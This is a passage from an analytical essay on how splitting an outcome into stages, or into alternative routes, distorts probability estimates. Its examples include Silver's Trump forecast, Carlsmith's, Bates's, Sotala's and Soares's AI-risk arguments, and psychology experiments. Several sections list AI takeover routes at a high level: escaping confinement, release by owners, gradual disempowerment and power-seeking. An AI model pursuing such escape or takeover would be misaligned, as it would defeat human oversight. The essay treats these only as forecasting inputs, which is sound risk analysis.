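A forecaster who can't tell which kind of candidate this is should give any one stage, considered alone, a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. Multiplying six of these gives 1.6%, the product behind Silver's 2% for Trump. The right answer comes from working out each case separately:

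0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 0.106 + 0.003 = 0.11

So the true chance is 11%, about seven times the naive product. Nearly all of that 11% comes from the possibility that the candidate is strong.

Passing a stage doesn't make the candidate any stronger in this model. It tells the forecaster something about how strong the candidate was all along, and so each later stage deserves a higher number:

| Stage | Chance the candidate is strong, given passes so far | Chance of passing this stage |
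|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% |
| 3 | 56% | 68% |
| 4 | 74% | 77% |
| 5 | 86% | 83% |
| 6 | 94% | 87% |

After four passes, the chance of passing both remaining stages is 72%, compared with the naive forecaster's 25%. Prediction markets gave Trump about 75% after four stages, but the similarity isn't evidence about Trump, because different inputs would have produced a different figure. If strong candidates passed each stage 70% of the time and the rest 45%, the chance of passing any single stage, considered alone, would still be 50%. The true chance of passing all six would then be only 3%, and the chance of passing the last two after four successes would be 37%.

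Partial updating can still leave the final estimate much too low. A forecaster who raises the later numbers above 50%, but only half as far as the table does at each stage, gets a product of 4.6%. That is less than half the right answer, although no single number is off by more than about 18 percentage points.

Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had made this kind of mistake by keeping his original picture of Trump in mind when he imagined him collecting delegates in the spring. One remedy is to include the common factor as a separate line, as the calculation above does, and estimate the stages separately for each case. This works only if the forecaster thinks of the factor. Engineers have the same difficulty with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts of a machine that were expected to fail independently.

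### When passing one stage makes the next less likely

For any two events, the chance of both is the product of their separate chances plus a correction called the covariance:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive if the events tend to happen together and negative if one tends to prevent the other. In the candidate model it is 0.04 for each pair of stages, so the chance of passing both is 29%, rather than the 25% it would be if the stages were independent.

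Stages of an AI catastrophe could easily be negatively correlated. An AI system that openly tried to gain power might frighten governments into shutting such systems down. Suppose such an attempt has a 50% chance of happening, and governments have a 50% chance of failing to act overall but only a 30% chance of failing once they have seen an attempt. Multiplying the two overall probabilities gives 25%, but the correct answer is 15%. A forecaster who had learned to always raise the later numbers would make this error worse.

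The same incident could also have the opposite effect, because an AI that tries to gain power has shown that its developers' safety methods don't work. Probability theory can't determine which effect is larger, because that depends on the stages. Anyone who says that a particular stepwise estimate is too low because of insufficient updating needs to name the common factor and explain why it outweighs any opposing effects.

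### Carlsmith's reviewers

The LessWrong user AronT makes the most detailed case that people update too little. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that critics of stepwise estimates worry too much about omitted routes and too little about links between the stages. AronT gives a 75% probability that the post's claims are largely correct.

AronT argues that some habits of thought affect many predictions at once. A person who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps will tend to think both that AI will be hard to align and that a misaligned system could take over. A person who thinks commercial incentives usually defeat caution will expect companies to build advanced AI and to deploy it dangerously. When people who lack these habits imagine an early stage coming true, they can change their prediction about that stage easily enough. AronT thinks they find it much harder to change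 the habit of thought behind that prediction, so their probabilities for later stages stay too low.

For example, AronT took the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report on AI takeover had given to its six premises, converted them to log odds, and calculated the correlation between each pair. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. If each had been equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, the chance of 13 or more positive ones would have been only 0.4%.

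AronT told readers to put almost no trust in this calculation. The 15 correlations come from the same few people and aren't independent, so the 0.4% is wrong. Even a correct figure would give the chance of seeing such data if there were no pattern, not the chance that there is no pattern. AronT also wondered whether the calculation would have gone into the post if it had come out the other way.

The handling of the data gives another reason for doubt. AronT left out one anonymous reviewer and filled in Soares's answers by splitting one 95% estimate evenly between two premises and another 95% estimate evenly among three, which gives Soares 97 or 98% on five of the six premises. With only about ten reviewers, one person with very high numbers on five premises can raise ten of the 15 correlations between premises.

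Even with better data, a correlation between reviewers' estimates would not show that the events depend on each other. If a group of people estimated how likely a certain bridge in Norway was to close this winter, and then did the same for a bridge in Chile, those who are gloomy about bridges would probably give high answers to both questions, yet neither closure makes the other more likely. The probabilities in Carlsmith's argument are also already conditional on the earlier premises. A reviewer who had updated perfectly on those premises could still give a higher probability than the other reviewers to every premise.

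The correlations are weak evidence that some general outlook influences several of a reviewer's answers. They don't show whether reviewers update too little. To test that, someone would have to ask the same people about a late stage twice, with and without the assumption that the earlier stages have happened, and then compare the change with what they say when the earlier stages actually happen.

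### Surprises as evidence for a rival

The correlations matter more to someone who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. AronT points out that people usually estimate the risk from AI because somebody else has given a much higher number. If the early stages then happen, this counts against the doubter's view of the world and in favour of the view of the person who predicted them.

AronT compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. On Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing. The three losses showed that the market's prices were better than the trader's, even though the trader learned nothing from them about how to value an aircraft manufacturer and may have had unrelated reasons for each bet. AronT thinks this sort of lesson, in which you learn that someone else's predictions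 are better than yours without learning how to think as they do, is especially hard to absorb when the losses are only imagined.

A simple example shows the size of the effect. Suppose you give each of four stages a 30% chance, a rival gives each 90%, and you start out 90% sure that your numbers are right. Each stage that happens is three times as likely on the rival's numbers as on yours. After three stages have happened, you should be 75% sure that the rival is right, and your probability for the fourth should have risen to 75%. Your probability for all four stages should have been 7.3% from the beginning, nine times the 0.8% you get by multiplying your own numbers.

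You can catch the worst mistakes of this kind quickly, without imagining any of the stages. If you think there's a 10% chance that the rival is right, and the rival gives the whole sequence a 66% chance, your own estimate can't be below 6.6%.

How much the argument moves you depends on how much you trusted the rival at the start. With 1% trust instead of 10%, three surprises would raise your probability for the fourth stage to 43%. It also depends on whether someone who was right about one stage is more likely to be right about the next. Someone who correctly predicted that companies would race to build powerful AI may have no special insight into whether the AI could defeat an army. Stages that both people expected aren't evidence for one over the other.

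### The analogy with logical induction

AronT supports this argument with a mathematical result. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. It calls a reasoner a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's prices while risking only a limited amount.

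AronT combines two theorems from Garrabrant and colleagues. The first applies to an endless list of provable statements that a computer can write out quickly, even if the proofs take far longer to find. The probability that a logical inductor gives to the nth statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time and make at least five cents of profit whenever a proof arrived. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to the mathematician G.H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures. After confirming enough of them, Hardy could trust the next one long before he had a proof.

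The other theorem says that a logical inductor remains one if it assumes extra statements, as though they were new axioms. Now take an endless list of statements ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on that a computer can write out quickly and that don't contradict the existing axioms or one another. Once the whole list is added to the axioms, every statement on it becomes trivially provable, so the inductor learns to expect the next one:

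P_n(ψ_{n+1} given ψ₁ and ψ₂ and … and ψ_n) → 1 as n → ∞

This holds even if none of the statements logically implies another, and no matter how improbable each one looked beforehand. AronT concludes that an ideal reasoner comes to trust a simple source that keeps being right, without needing to understand how the source works.

The theorem supports that moral, but only for an infinite list. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that convergence may take a very long time, and they call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also prove that a logical inductor remains one even if you replace its probabilities with nonsense on any finite number of days. It could therefore give 40% to each of the first six statements, regardless of what came before. Early on, it might even commit the conjunction fallacy, as in one of their examples, where it gives 12% to two statements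 together and 1% to one of them alone.

A list of six stages is far too short for the theorem to imply anything about it. The theorem can't show that a given conditional probability is too low, or even that it should be higher than the one before.

An older and simpler model does give numbers for short lists. Suppose every stage has the same unknown chance of success, and every possible value of that chance is equally likely beforehand. Then the probability of passing the next stage after passing k stages is (k + 1)/(k + 2). This probability rises from 50% at the first stage to 67% at the second, 75% at the third and 86% at the sixth, and the product of all six is one in seven, or 14%. But this rise depends entirely on the assumption that all the stages share one success rate, which a defender of a low estimate would deny.

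### Uncertainty about the numbers themselves

Someone making a stepwise estimate may feel unable to give a single probability for a stage. Suppose there are six stages, you think the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and learning one wouldn't change your estimates of the others. Because the probabilities are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, which is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. You should therefore give the same overall probability as if you were certain that the right number for each stage was 50%.

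It greatly changes the typical result. In the median case, three of the inputs are 90% and three are 10%, and the product is 0.07%, less than a twentieth of the mean. The mean is much higher because of a few rare combinations. Only one case in 64 has all six inputs at 90%, but its product is 53%, and it alone contributes more than half of the 1.6% mean.

If the inputs are linked, the mean changes too. Suppose the right numbers are equally likely to be all 90% or all 10%, perhaps because one of two experts has understood the problem and the other hasn't. The average for each stage is still 50%, but the mean of the product is 27%, about 17 times as high as before. This is the same as the candidate model, except that the uncertainty is about which expert is right rather than how strong the candidate is.

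### Bates's analysis of AI risk

In the 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates argued that the gap between the mean and the typical case had led people to overestimate the danger from AI. Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but had no 2070 deadline and separated out deliberate misuse.

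The average answers ranged from 57%, for an AI becoming powerful enough to disempower nearly everyone, to 97%, for there being strong incentives to build such systems. Multiplying the six averages gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. Respondents who were asked directly for the overall probability gave an average of 23.2%. Among the experts, the multiplied estimate was 29.6% and the direct estimate was 39.1%.

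The stepwise figures are therefore about a fifth lower than the direct ones in one case and a quarter lower in the other. Critics of the method would expect a difference in this direction, but it is small compared with the sevenfold error in the candidate model. It could come from people updating too little or from routes to catastrophe that the steps omit, but the direct answers could equally be too high.

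Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. For each step, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It multiplied the six answers and repeated the process 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, and he concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists Bates among the six winners of a competition for work that might change the foundation's views on AI.

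Almost every respondent had put the overall risk above 1.6%. That figure approximates the geometric mean of odds for 5,000 products. Calculating it exactly means converting the products to odds, multiplying them, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability, but Bates's computer couldn't take the root. The ordinary mean of the same products was 9.65%.

Several readers replied that someone deciding how to act should use the ordinary mean. One of them imagined a game that you win only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is bent so that it lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with no way to tell which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so you should bet as if it were the mean, 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and anyone relying on it would refuse a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, even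 though that bet is worth $5 on average.

The readers are right about betting. Bates weakly preferred the geometric mean but cared more about the spread of results. Bates argued that if the risk is either tiny or very large, funders should put more effort into finding out which, because a plan designed for a middling risk would suit neither case. That advice is sensible, but the 5,000 products combine people's opinions, and the share of them below 3% is the probability of a low-risk world only if those opinions are a fair sample of what might be true.

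Another objection was that picking each answer from a different person treats the answers as independent. Respondents who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others, and random picking mixed their answers with those of optimists. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the mean of the products was 17.3%, compared with 9.65% from random picking, and the geometric mean of odds was 2.3%. Gaps in the survey data account for some of the difference. Bates accepted that random picking might have roughly halved the result, but thought that error tolerable when the estimates varied by a factor of ten or more.

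The lowest answers also had a large influence. At a reader's suggestion, Bates removed the top and bottom tenth of the answers to each question, and the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%. If a respondent answers 1% at any step, every product that includes that answer is at most 1%, however high the other five are.

The choice between means of 9.65% and 17.3% depends on the same question as the candidate model. The higher mean comes from assuming that whoever is right about one step is right about all of them, and the lower from assuming that being right about one step is no guide to the rest. Neither assumption is very plausible, so a fair average of these 42 people's views probably lies between the two means.

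## Routes to the outcome that the listed stages leave out

The gap between Bates's direct and stepwise estimates may partly reflect ways to reach a catastrophe that the stages left out. An outcome can happen with all the listed stages, or it can happen although at least one of them fails. Its probability is therefore a sum:

P(outcome) = P(outcome and all stages occur) + P(outcome and some stage fails)

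If completing the list guarantees the outcome, the first term is the product of the stage probabilities. The second term can't be negative, so the product is a lower bound on the probability of the outcome, provided the stage estimates are right. If those estimates are inflated, the product may be above the true probability.

Suppose the listed path has a 5% probability and the outcome has a 4% probability of happening some other way. The total is 9%, nearly double the stepwise estimate. Some stage fails in 95% of cases, and the outcome needs to happen in only about one in 24 of those to produce the additional 4%. Omitted routes therefore affect low estimates much more than high ones. If the listed path had a 60% probability, the same one-in-24 chance in the remaining cases would add less than two percentage points.

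Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate existential outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that don't, such as a slow and permanent loss of human influence. Multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that humanity never recovers gives the probability of only the first kind. They point out that leaving out the second kind means assuming that its probability is zero.

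### Required and optional stages

A stage is required, and belongs in the product, if the outcome couldn't happen without it. Otherwise the stage is optional, and the estimator has to add back the chance of reaching the outcome without it.

A list of stages for an AI takeover might include "the AI escapes from its developers' confinement", with a probability of 20%. But an AI that never escapes could still take over if its owners let it out to run their business. If there is a 50% chance that they would let out an AI that hadn't escaped, the total chance that the AI gets free is 20% + 80% × 50% = 60%. If the later stages are equally likely either way, using 20% makes the final estimate a third of what it should be.

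The estimator could instead reword the stage as "the AI becomes free to act", which is required. This helps only if the estimator then thinks of the various ways the AI could become free. The wording can also be too broad. A stage such as "the AI gets into a position to take over" is almost certainly required, but it is almost as hard to judge as the whole outcome.

### Ways around the stages of an AI takeover

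Carlsmith describes his own estimates as lower bounds, although he would be much less worried if one of his premises turned out to be false. He gives three examples of catastrophes that his premises miss. An AI system might break out of its training environment and gain power without anyone choosing to deploy it. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives to do so. And a system might seek power without meeting his definition of an APS system, which has advanced capabilities, makes plans and understands what power would let it do.

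All three routes lead to the outcome Carlsmith is estimating, an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Misuse by people leads to a different outcome. If a dictator used an obedient AI to take permanent control of the world, that could be an existential catastrophe, but the AI wouldn't have sought power against its user's wishes. Carlsmith's estimate isn't wrong to exclude this case, but quoting it as the total risk from AI would be a mistake. The same is true of Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%, which also excludes misuse.

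Another route is a gradual loss of human influence, which requires neither a rebellious AI nor a dictator. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human work. If AI did nearly all of that work better, the dependence would end. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, for instance, would have little reason to give its citizens a say. People could lose their influence permanently "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems, even if each system did what its designers intended.

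This route also has stages. AI has to outcompete people in almost every role, institutions have to stop serving human interests, people have to fail to prevent it, and the loss has to be permanent. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He expects conflict and political movements to change the course of events, as they have with earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but think it could fail because companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. That might happen in some countries for some time, but it seems much less certain that it would happen everywhere and be irreversible.

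A stepwise estimate of this route is as sensitive to the chosen numbers as any other. Four stages at 50% each give 6%, and at 80% each they give 41%. Simply adding the result to the estimate for a takeover would double-count futures in which both occur, so only cases without a takeover add to the total.

### Sotala's alternative scenarios

Kaj Sotala, who has written about AI risk since well before Carlsmith's report, wanted to answer critics who said that the case for worry depended on a long series of events. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a series of blog posts, argues that there are several routes to disaster and that blocking one is not enough. He describes four ways in which AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

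- someone discovers the right algorithm when there is already plenty of computing power to run it;
- AI systems design faster and faster hardware for themselves;
- AI systems design more and more intelligent successors;
- people gradually hand over control of the economy.

Another post in the series covers how an AI might become free to act. It could escape, or its owners could release it because they wanted to make money, trusted it, thought confinement was wrong, or were desperate, perhaps while losing a war. It might also stay confined and still steer events as it wished because people had stopped questioning its advice. Sotala cites algorithmic trading as evidence that companies will take such risks, since the practice continued even after a software fault cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012.

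Most of these routes are alternatives within a stage. More ways to escape can raise the probability of the "free to act" stage to at most 100%, and an AI that escapes still needs an advantage over humanity and goals that lead it to use that advantage against people. If there is a 30% chance that a powerful AI would have harmful goals, the combined probability of all scenarios that depend on such goals can't exceed 30%. A commenter on *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a LessWrong thread about the posts, complained that Sotala had left out many other things that would also have to happen.

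Some of the scenarios also end short of extinction. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) combines the alternatives into several short stories. In one, many fairly weak AI systems rebel early, because each reasons that a stronger rival may act first, and they do enormous damage before people contain them. Sotala calls an event catastrophic if it kills at least ten million people, which is far short of extinction. He suggests that the resulting turmoil could make a later AI failure worse, but this route would count towards an existential catastrophe only if that happened too.

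Many takeover scenarios share another premise, that AI systems with very different goals would all find power useful and so try to get it. Philosophers call this kind of claim the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for an AI takeover needs a strong version of the thesis, which its leading defences don't establish. If he is right, escape, voluntary release and habitual trust all become less dangerous. Misuse and gradual disempowerment are largely unaffected, so they are better candidates for separate routes.

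The routes to catastrophe aren't independent, since blocking one may make another more likely. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of letting only governments and trusted companies use the most advanced models. This would make some kinds of misuse harder, but it could also concentrate power in a few hands.

### Soares's list of things that must go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) puts the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence within our lifetimes above 90%. When people told him that catastrophe seemed to require a narrow set of circumstances, he replied that survival was the outcome that required one.

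He sorts what has to go right into three groups. The state of the world has to allow a careful organisation enough time to build a safe system and use it to prevent others from building dangerous ones. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, which means foreseeing every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. And the leading organisation has to tell real solutions from fake ones, under great pressure, without leaking its technology. If survival requires all of this, any single failure leads to ruin. If each group had an independent 50% chance of going right, the chance of ruin would be 87.5%.

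Soares anticipates the objection that he is committing the "dual fallacy" by multiplying chances of success that are correlated. He agrees they are, because a civilisation competent enough to solve one of these problems would probably be better at the others. He also accepts that listing more problems can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

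Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent. If it is, it has an 80% chance of success in each group, and otherwise it has a 10% chance in each. The overall chance of success in any one group is then 17%, and multiplying three of these gives a 0.5% chance of survival. The correct figure is 5.2%, about ten times as high. If the chance that humanity is competent were 40% instead, the chance of survival would be 21%.

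Soares's conclusion therefore depends much more on his low opinion of humanity's competence than on the length of his list. He bases that opinion partly on the US government's response to COVID, which included a ban on private testing, and partly on his view that most alignment research avoids the hardest problems. This is some evidence that institutions will handle AI badly, but it seems weak support for a figure above 90%. Governments and companies have handled other dangers better than they handled COVID, and they might take AI more seriously after a major accident. Soares considers the idea that an accident would help wishful thinking, since the pandemic was also a warning.

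The test for optional stages also applies to a list of what survival requires. Soares concedes that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination, and that people might avoid the alignment problem by first learning to simulate human brains on computers. A more serious omission, raised by a commenter called titotal, is that the list assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If the AI might lose, people could fail at much of the list and still survive.

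Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human scientific ability is poor compared with what is possible. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about the board game Go after about three days of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and allows unlimited practice, while a takeover would have to succeed against people trying to stop it. Bensinger calls the example a strong hint about science, but not a proof.

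Soares's routes to ruin also share a premise, which is that an early rogue AI could defeat humanity. The EA Forum uses his argument as its example of a disjunctive model and Carlsmith's as its example of a conjunctive one, but the two are more alike than this suggests. If an early rogue AI had only a 60% chance of defeating humanity, the chance of ruin from early systems would be at most 60%, however many ways there were to produce such an AI.

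### Adding up too many routes

Listing many routes can push an estimate towards certainty, just as listing many stages can push it towards zero. If six independent routes each have a 20% chance of leading to the outcome, the chance that at least one does is 74%, because 1 − 0.8⁶ = 0.74. Someone unsure about a loosely imagined route may write 20% because it sounds modest. If the right number for each route was 5%, the correct total is 26%.

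This is a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. It can be harder to spot than the original because people often leave out the arithmetic and say that the case for an outcome is "disjunctive", as if having many routes were enough to make it likely. A disjunctive argument can be sound, but it goes wrong if people overestimate how likely the individual routes are or underestimate how much they overlap.

Overlap alone can make a very large difference. Here all six routes have a 20% chance:

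| How the six routes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| They all succeed or all fail together | 20% |
| They all need a premise that is 30% likely, but are otherwise independent | 30% |
| They are independent | 74% |
| They overlap as little as possible | 100% |

*AI doom is not only disjunctive* tries to allow for this. It multiplies the probabilities of several conditions to get a 5.25% chance of disaster, then considers that people will probably build a very large number of advanced AI systems. With 100 systems that each carried this risk, disaster would be 99.5% likely if the risks were independent, but still only 5.25% likely if they were perfectly correlated. The post calls the outcomes "highly correlated" and settles on about 25%, which is what five or six independent systems would give. That is a reasonable compromise, but it depends almost entirely on a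 judgment about correlation that the original conditions don't supply.

A safer way to add routes is to estimate each one assuming the earlier ones have failed. In the table's second row, the first route has a 20% chance. If it fails, the shared premise is probably false, so the second route's chance drops to 8%. If that fails too, the third route's chance drops to 3%. An estimator who still gives the later routes 20% has updated too little on the earlier failures, much as Silver may have updated too little on Trump's successes.

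## How splitting an event into stages changes people's probability judgments

When people list the routes to a catastrophe, or the stages leading to one, they judge its parts instead of the whole, and their overall probability estimate can change even if they learn nothing new. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect. Most of their experiments split an event into alternatives, any one of which would be enough. Far fewer split an event into stages that must all occur, as the estimates accused of the multiple-stage fallacy do.

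### Splitting an event into alternatives

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students how likely a randomly chosen American death was to have a particular cause. The students gave natural causes an average of 58% when judging them as a single category. When they judged the parts separately, they gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, for a total of 73%. This total was closer to the truth, since natural causes accounted for more than 90% of deaths.

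The students may have taken the list as a hint that its items were common. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to use the last digit of their own phone number as a number of children, and to estimate the percentage of married couples with that many. The digit gave no hint about how common that family size was, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Stanford physicians showed the same effect when they judged the case of an imaginary emergency patient.

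Tversky and Koehler's explanation is that people compare the support for a hypothesis, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, with the support for the alternative:

judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the parts of A reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, so the parts together have at least as much support as the whole. Suppose A has a support of 6 and the alternative, B, has 4, so people give A a probability of 6/(6 + 4), or 60%. If splitting A raises its support to 8, they give it 67%. If splitting B instead raises B's support to 6, the probability they give A falls to 50%.

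Later experiments found exceptions. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) varied whether the listed examples were typical of their category. Typical examples made no difference, and atypical ones lowered the judged probability. In an example from *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment*, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Sloman and colleagues think people interpret a category through its typical members, so a list of atypical ones draws attention away from the typical ones.

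Even when different people judge two opposing claims, their probabilities can add up to too little. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and asked others how likely the reverse was. The average answers added up to less than 100%, presumably because neither group knew much in favour of the claim it was given.

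Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, distinguish two procedures used in these experiments. When people judge each part separately, the sum of their answers almost always exceeds their judgment of the whole. When they make one judgment of a description that lists some of the parts, their answer can be higher or lower than it is without the list. A stepwise estimate resembles the first procedure, except that the estimator multiplies the answers instead of adding them.

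### Stages as ways to fail

A list of stages describes one way for an outcome to happen and many ways for it not to happen, since the sequence could stop at any stage. Reading the list therefore splits the possibility that the outcome doesn't happen into separate parts, which according to Tversky and Koehler lowers the probability people assign to the outcome. Kaufman's list of 31 things that might go wrong with cryonics is an extreme case. Yudkowsky remarked that regrouping the steps could make cryonics look almost certain to work, which is close to what support theory predicts.

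This effect could lower the estimate even of someone who read all 31 risks and then gave a single overall probability, because it doesn't depend on multiplication. It isn't necessarily an error. The students who judged heart disease and cancer separately gave a more accurate total, and someone who had forgotten that cryonics companies can go bankrupt ought to become more pessimistic when reminded.

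### Judging a compound event as a whole

People who judge a sequence without splitting it make a different mistake. Bar-Hillel, in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of them. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe three of the bets:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
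| Draw a red marble seven times running from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the first bet to the second and the second to the third, the reverse of the correct order. Tversky and Kahneman think people start from the probability of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and don't move far enough from it. People therefore overestimate the chance that everything on a list will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one thing will.

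The differences between these bets are tiny, so the choices don't show how large the error is, but the same tendency appears in other settings. Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, studied choices made in several steps, and Tversky and Kahneman cite the group's 1972 follow-up as further evidence that people overestimate the probability of such sequences. Beyth-Marom, in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, tested repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links between them. People seemed to use different strategies in different situations, but every strategy led them to overestimate the probability of the conjunction.

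In the marble experiment, splitting the event into stages removes the error, because multiplying the seven 90% probabilities together gives the correct answer of 48%. Written reminders may also help. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that more experience with the separate events didn't stop people from overestimating the combination, but that a memory aid showing the separate probabilities reduced the error. These results support stepwise estimation, but they come from problems in which the separate probabilities are known or can be learned from experience. The probabilities of the stages of an AI catastrophe can't be determined in those ways.

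Tversky and Kahneman used the two errors to explain why people are too optimistic about plans, which usually need many things to go right, and why they underestimate the danger of complicated machines such as nuclear reactors, which can fail if any of several parts fails. If this carries over to AI, someone who pictures catastrophe as a long series of events that must all happen will tend to judge it too likely, while someone who thinks any one of many failures could cause it will tend to judge it too unlikely. Soares and Carlsmith could therefore make opposite errors about the same future if they judged it as a whole.

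### Stated probabilities drift towards the middle

Splitting an event has its own cost, because people's answers about the parts tend to lie too close to 50%. This is probability compression. Zhu and colleagues explain it by asking how people arrive at a probability in the first place. Someone who wonders whether they could hit a coconut at a village fair remembers or imagines a few throws and counts the hits. If the only throw that comes to mind was a hit, the count gives 100%, which is far too confident. Zhu and colleagues propose that people allow for this as if they had seen a few extra hits and the same number of extra misses. With one of each, a single hit gives two in three. If someone imagines N cases and adds β of each kind, the average answer is

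(N × P + β) / (N + 2β)

where P is the proportion that an unlimited number of imagined cases would give.

Costello and Watts (2016), in *A model of conditional probability judgment*, derive an equivalent formula from faulty memory. They suppose that people count remembered cases but misread each one with a small probability d, taking a rainy day for a dry one or a dry day for a rainy one. The average answer is then

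(1 − 2d) × P + d

Misreading 10% of cases has the same average effect as imagining eight cases and adding one where the stage happens and one where it doesn't. In both models, a stage that should be rated 95% likely is rated 0.8 × 95% + 10% = 86% likely on average.

Each answer is nine points too low, but the errors compound. Six stages at 95% each multiply to 74%, while six at 86% multiply to 40%. For stages that are less likely than not, the answers are too high. A stage that should get 20% gets 26%, and the product of six such answers is nearly five times too high.

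A single very unlikely stage can reverse the error and make the stepwise estimate too high, even if the other stages are likely. If five stages each have a correct probability of 95% and a sixth has 5%, the correct product is 3.9%. The compressed answers are 86% for each of the five and 14% for the sixth, and they multiply to 6.6%. A critic therefore has to check the numbers before blaming compression for a low estimate.

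Compression can't explain Bentham's Bulldog's low estimate of catastrophe. Undoing the compression in the example would change his five stages to 100%, 25%, 25%, 37.5% and 87.5%, which would lower his estimate from 2.6% to 2.1%. By contrast, Kaufman thought most of the stages in his cryonics estimate were likely to succeed, and a correction of about this size would have raised the estimate enough for him to sign up.

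Lichtenstein and colleagues found that most groups were overconfident, meaning that their stated probabilities were too far from the middle. This can be true even if people also compress their probabilities toward the middle, because compression is measured against what their own memories and imagination support, and overconfidence against what happens. Someone with very one-sided memories could state a less extreme probability than those memories support and still be too extreme. An estimator who raises every 86% to 95% to undo compression might therefore make the answers worse.

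### Equal shares

The way a question divides up the possibilities also affects the answer. In experiments by Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), people who considered whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week tended towards a probability of one in two, as if "Sunday" and "not Sunday" were equally likely. People who considered which day would be the hottest tended towards one in seven. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found the same tendency in estimates made with the procedures that professional risk analysts use. They suspect that people typically start by giving every listed possibility the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Psychologists call the result partition dependence.

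A recent replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the effect but finds that it depends more on context than expected. The effect is probably stronger when people know little about the subject, which is a reason to suspect that it influences forecasts about AI.

In a stepwise estimate, the estimator answers a yes-or-no question about each stage. An estimator with no information would start from 50% each time, which over six stages gives the final outcome a probability of 1.6%. The estimator could instead answer a single question about where the sequence will stop, if it stops at all. That question has seven possible answers, one for each stage and one for getting through them all, and equal shares would give the outcome 14%. If asked only whether the outcome will happen, the same estimator would start from 50%.

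People usually know something, so the pull is only partial. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgment as a weighted mixture of the evidence and equal shares. Suppose the evidence supports 90% at each of six stages, which makes the outcome 53% likely, and people give equal shares a weight of one-fifth:

| How someone puts the question | Probability of the outcome |
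|---|---|
| Will the outcome happen? | 53% |
| At which stage will the sequence stop, if any? | 45% |
| Will each stage happen, given the earlier ones? (six questions, multiplied) | 30% |

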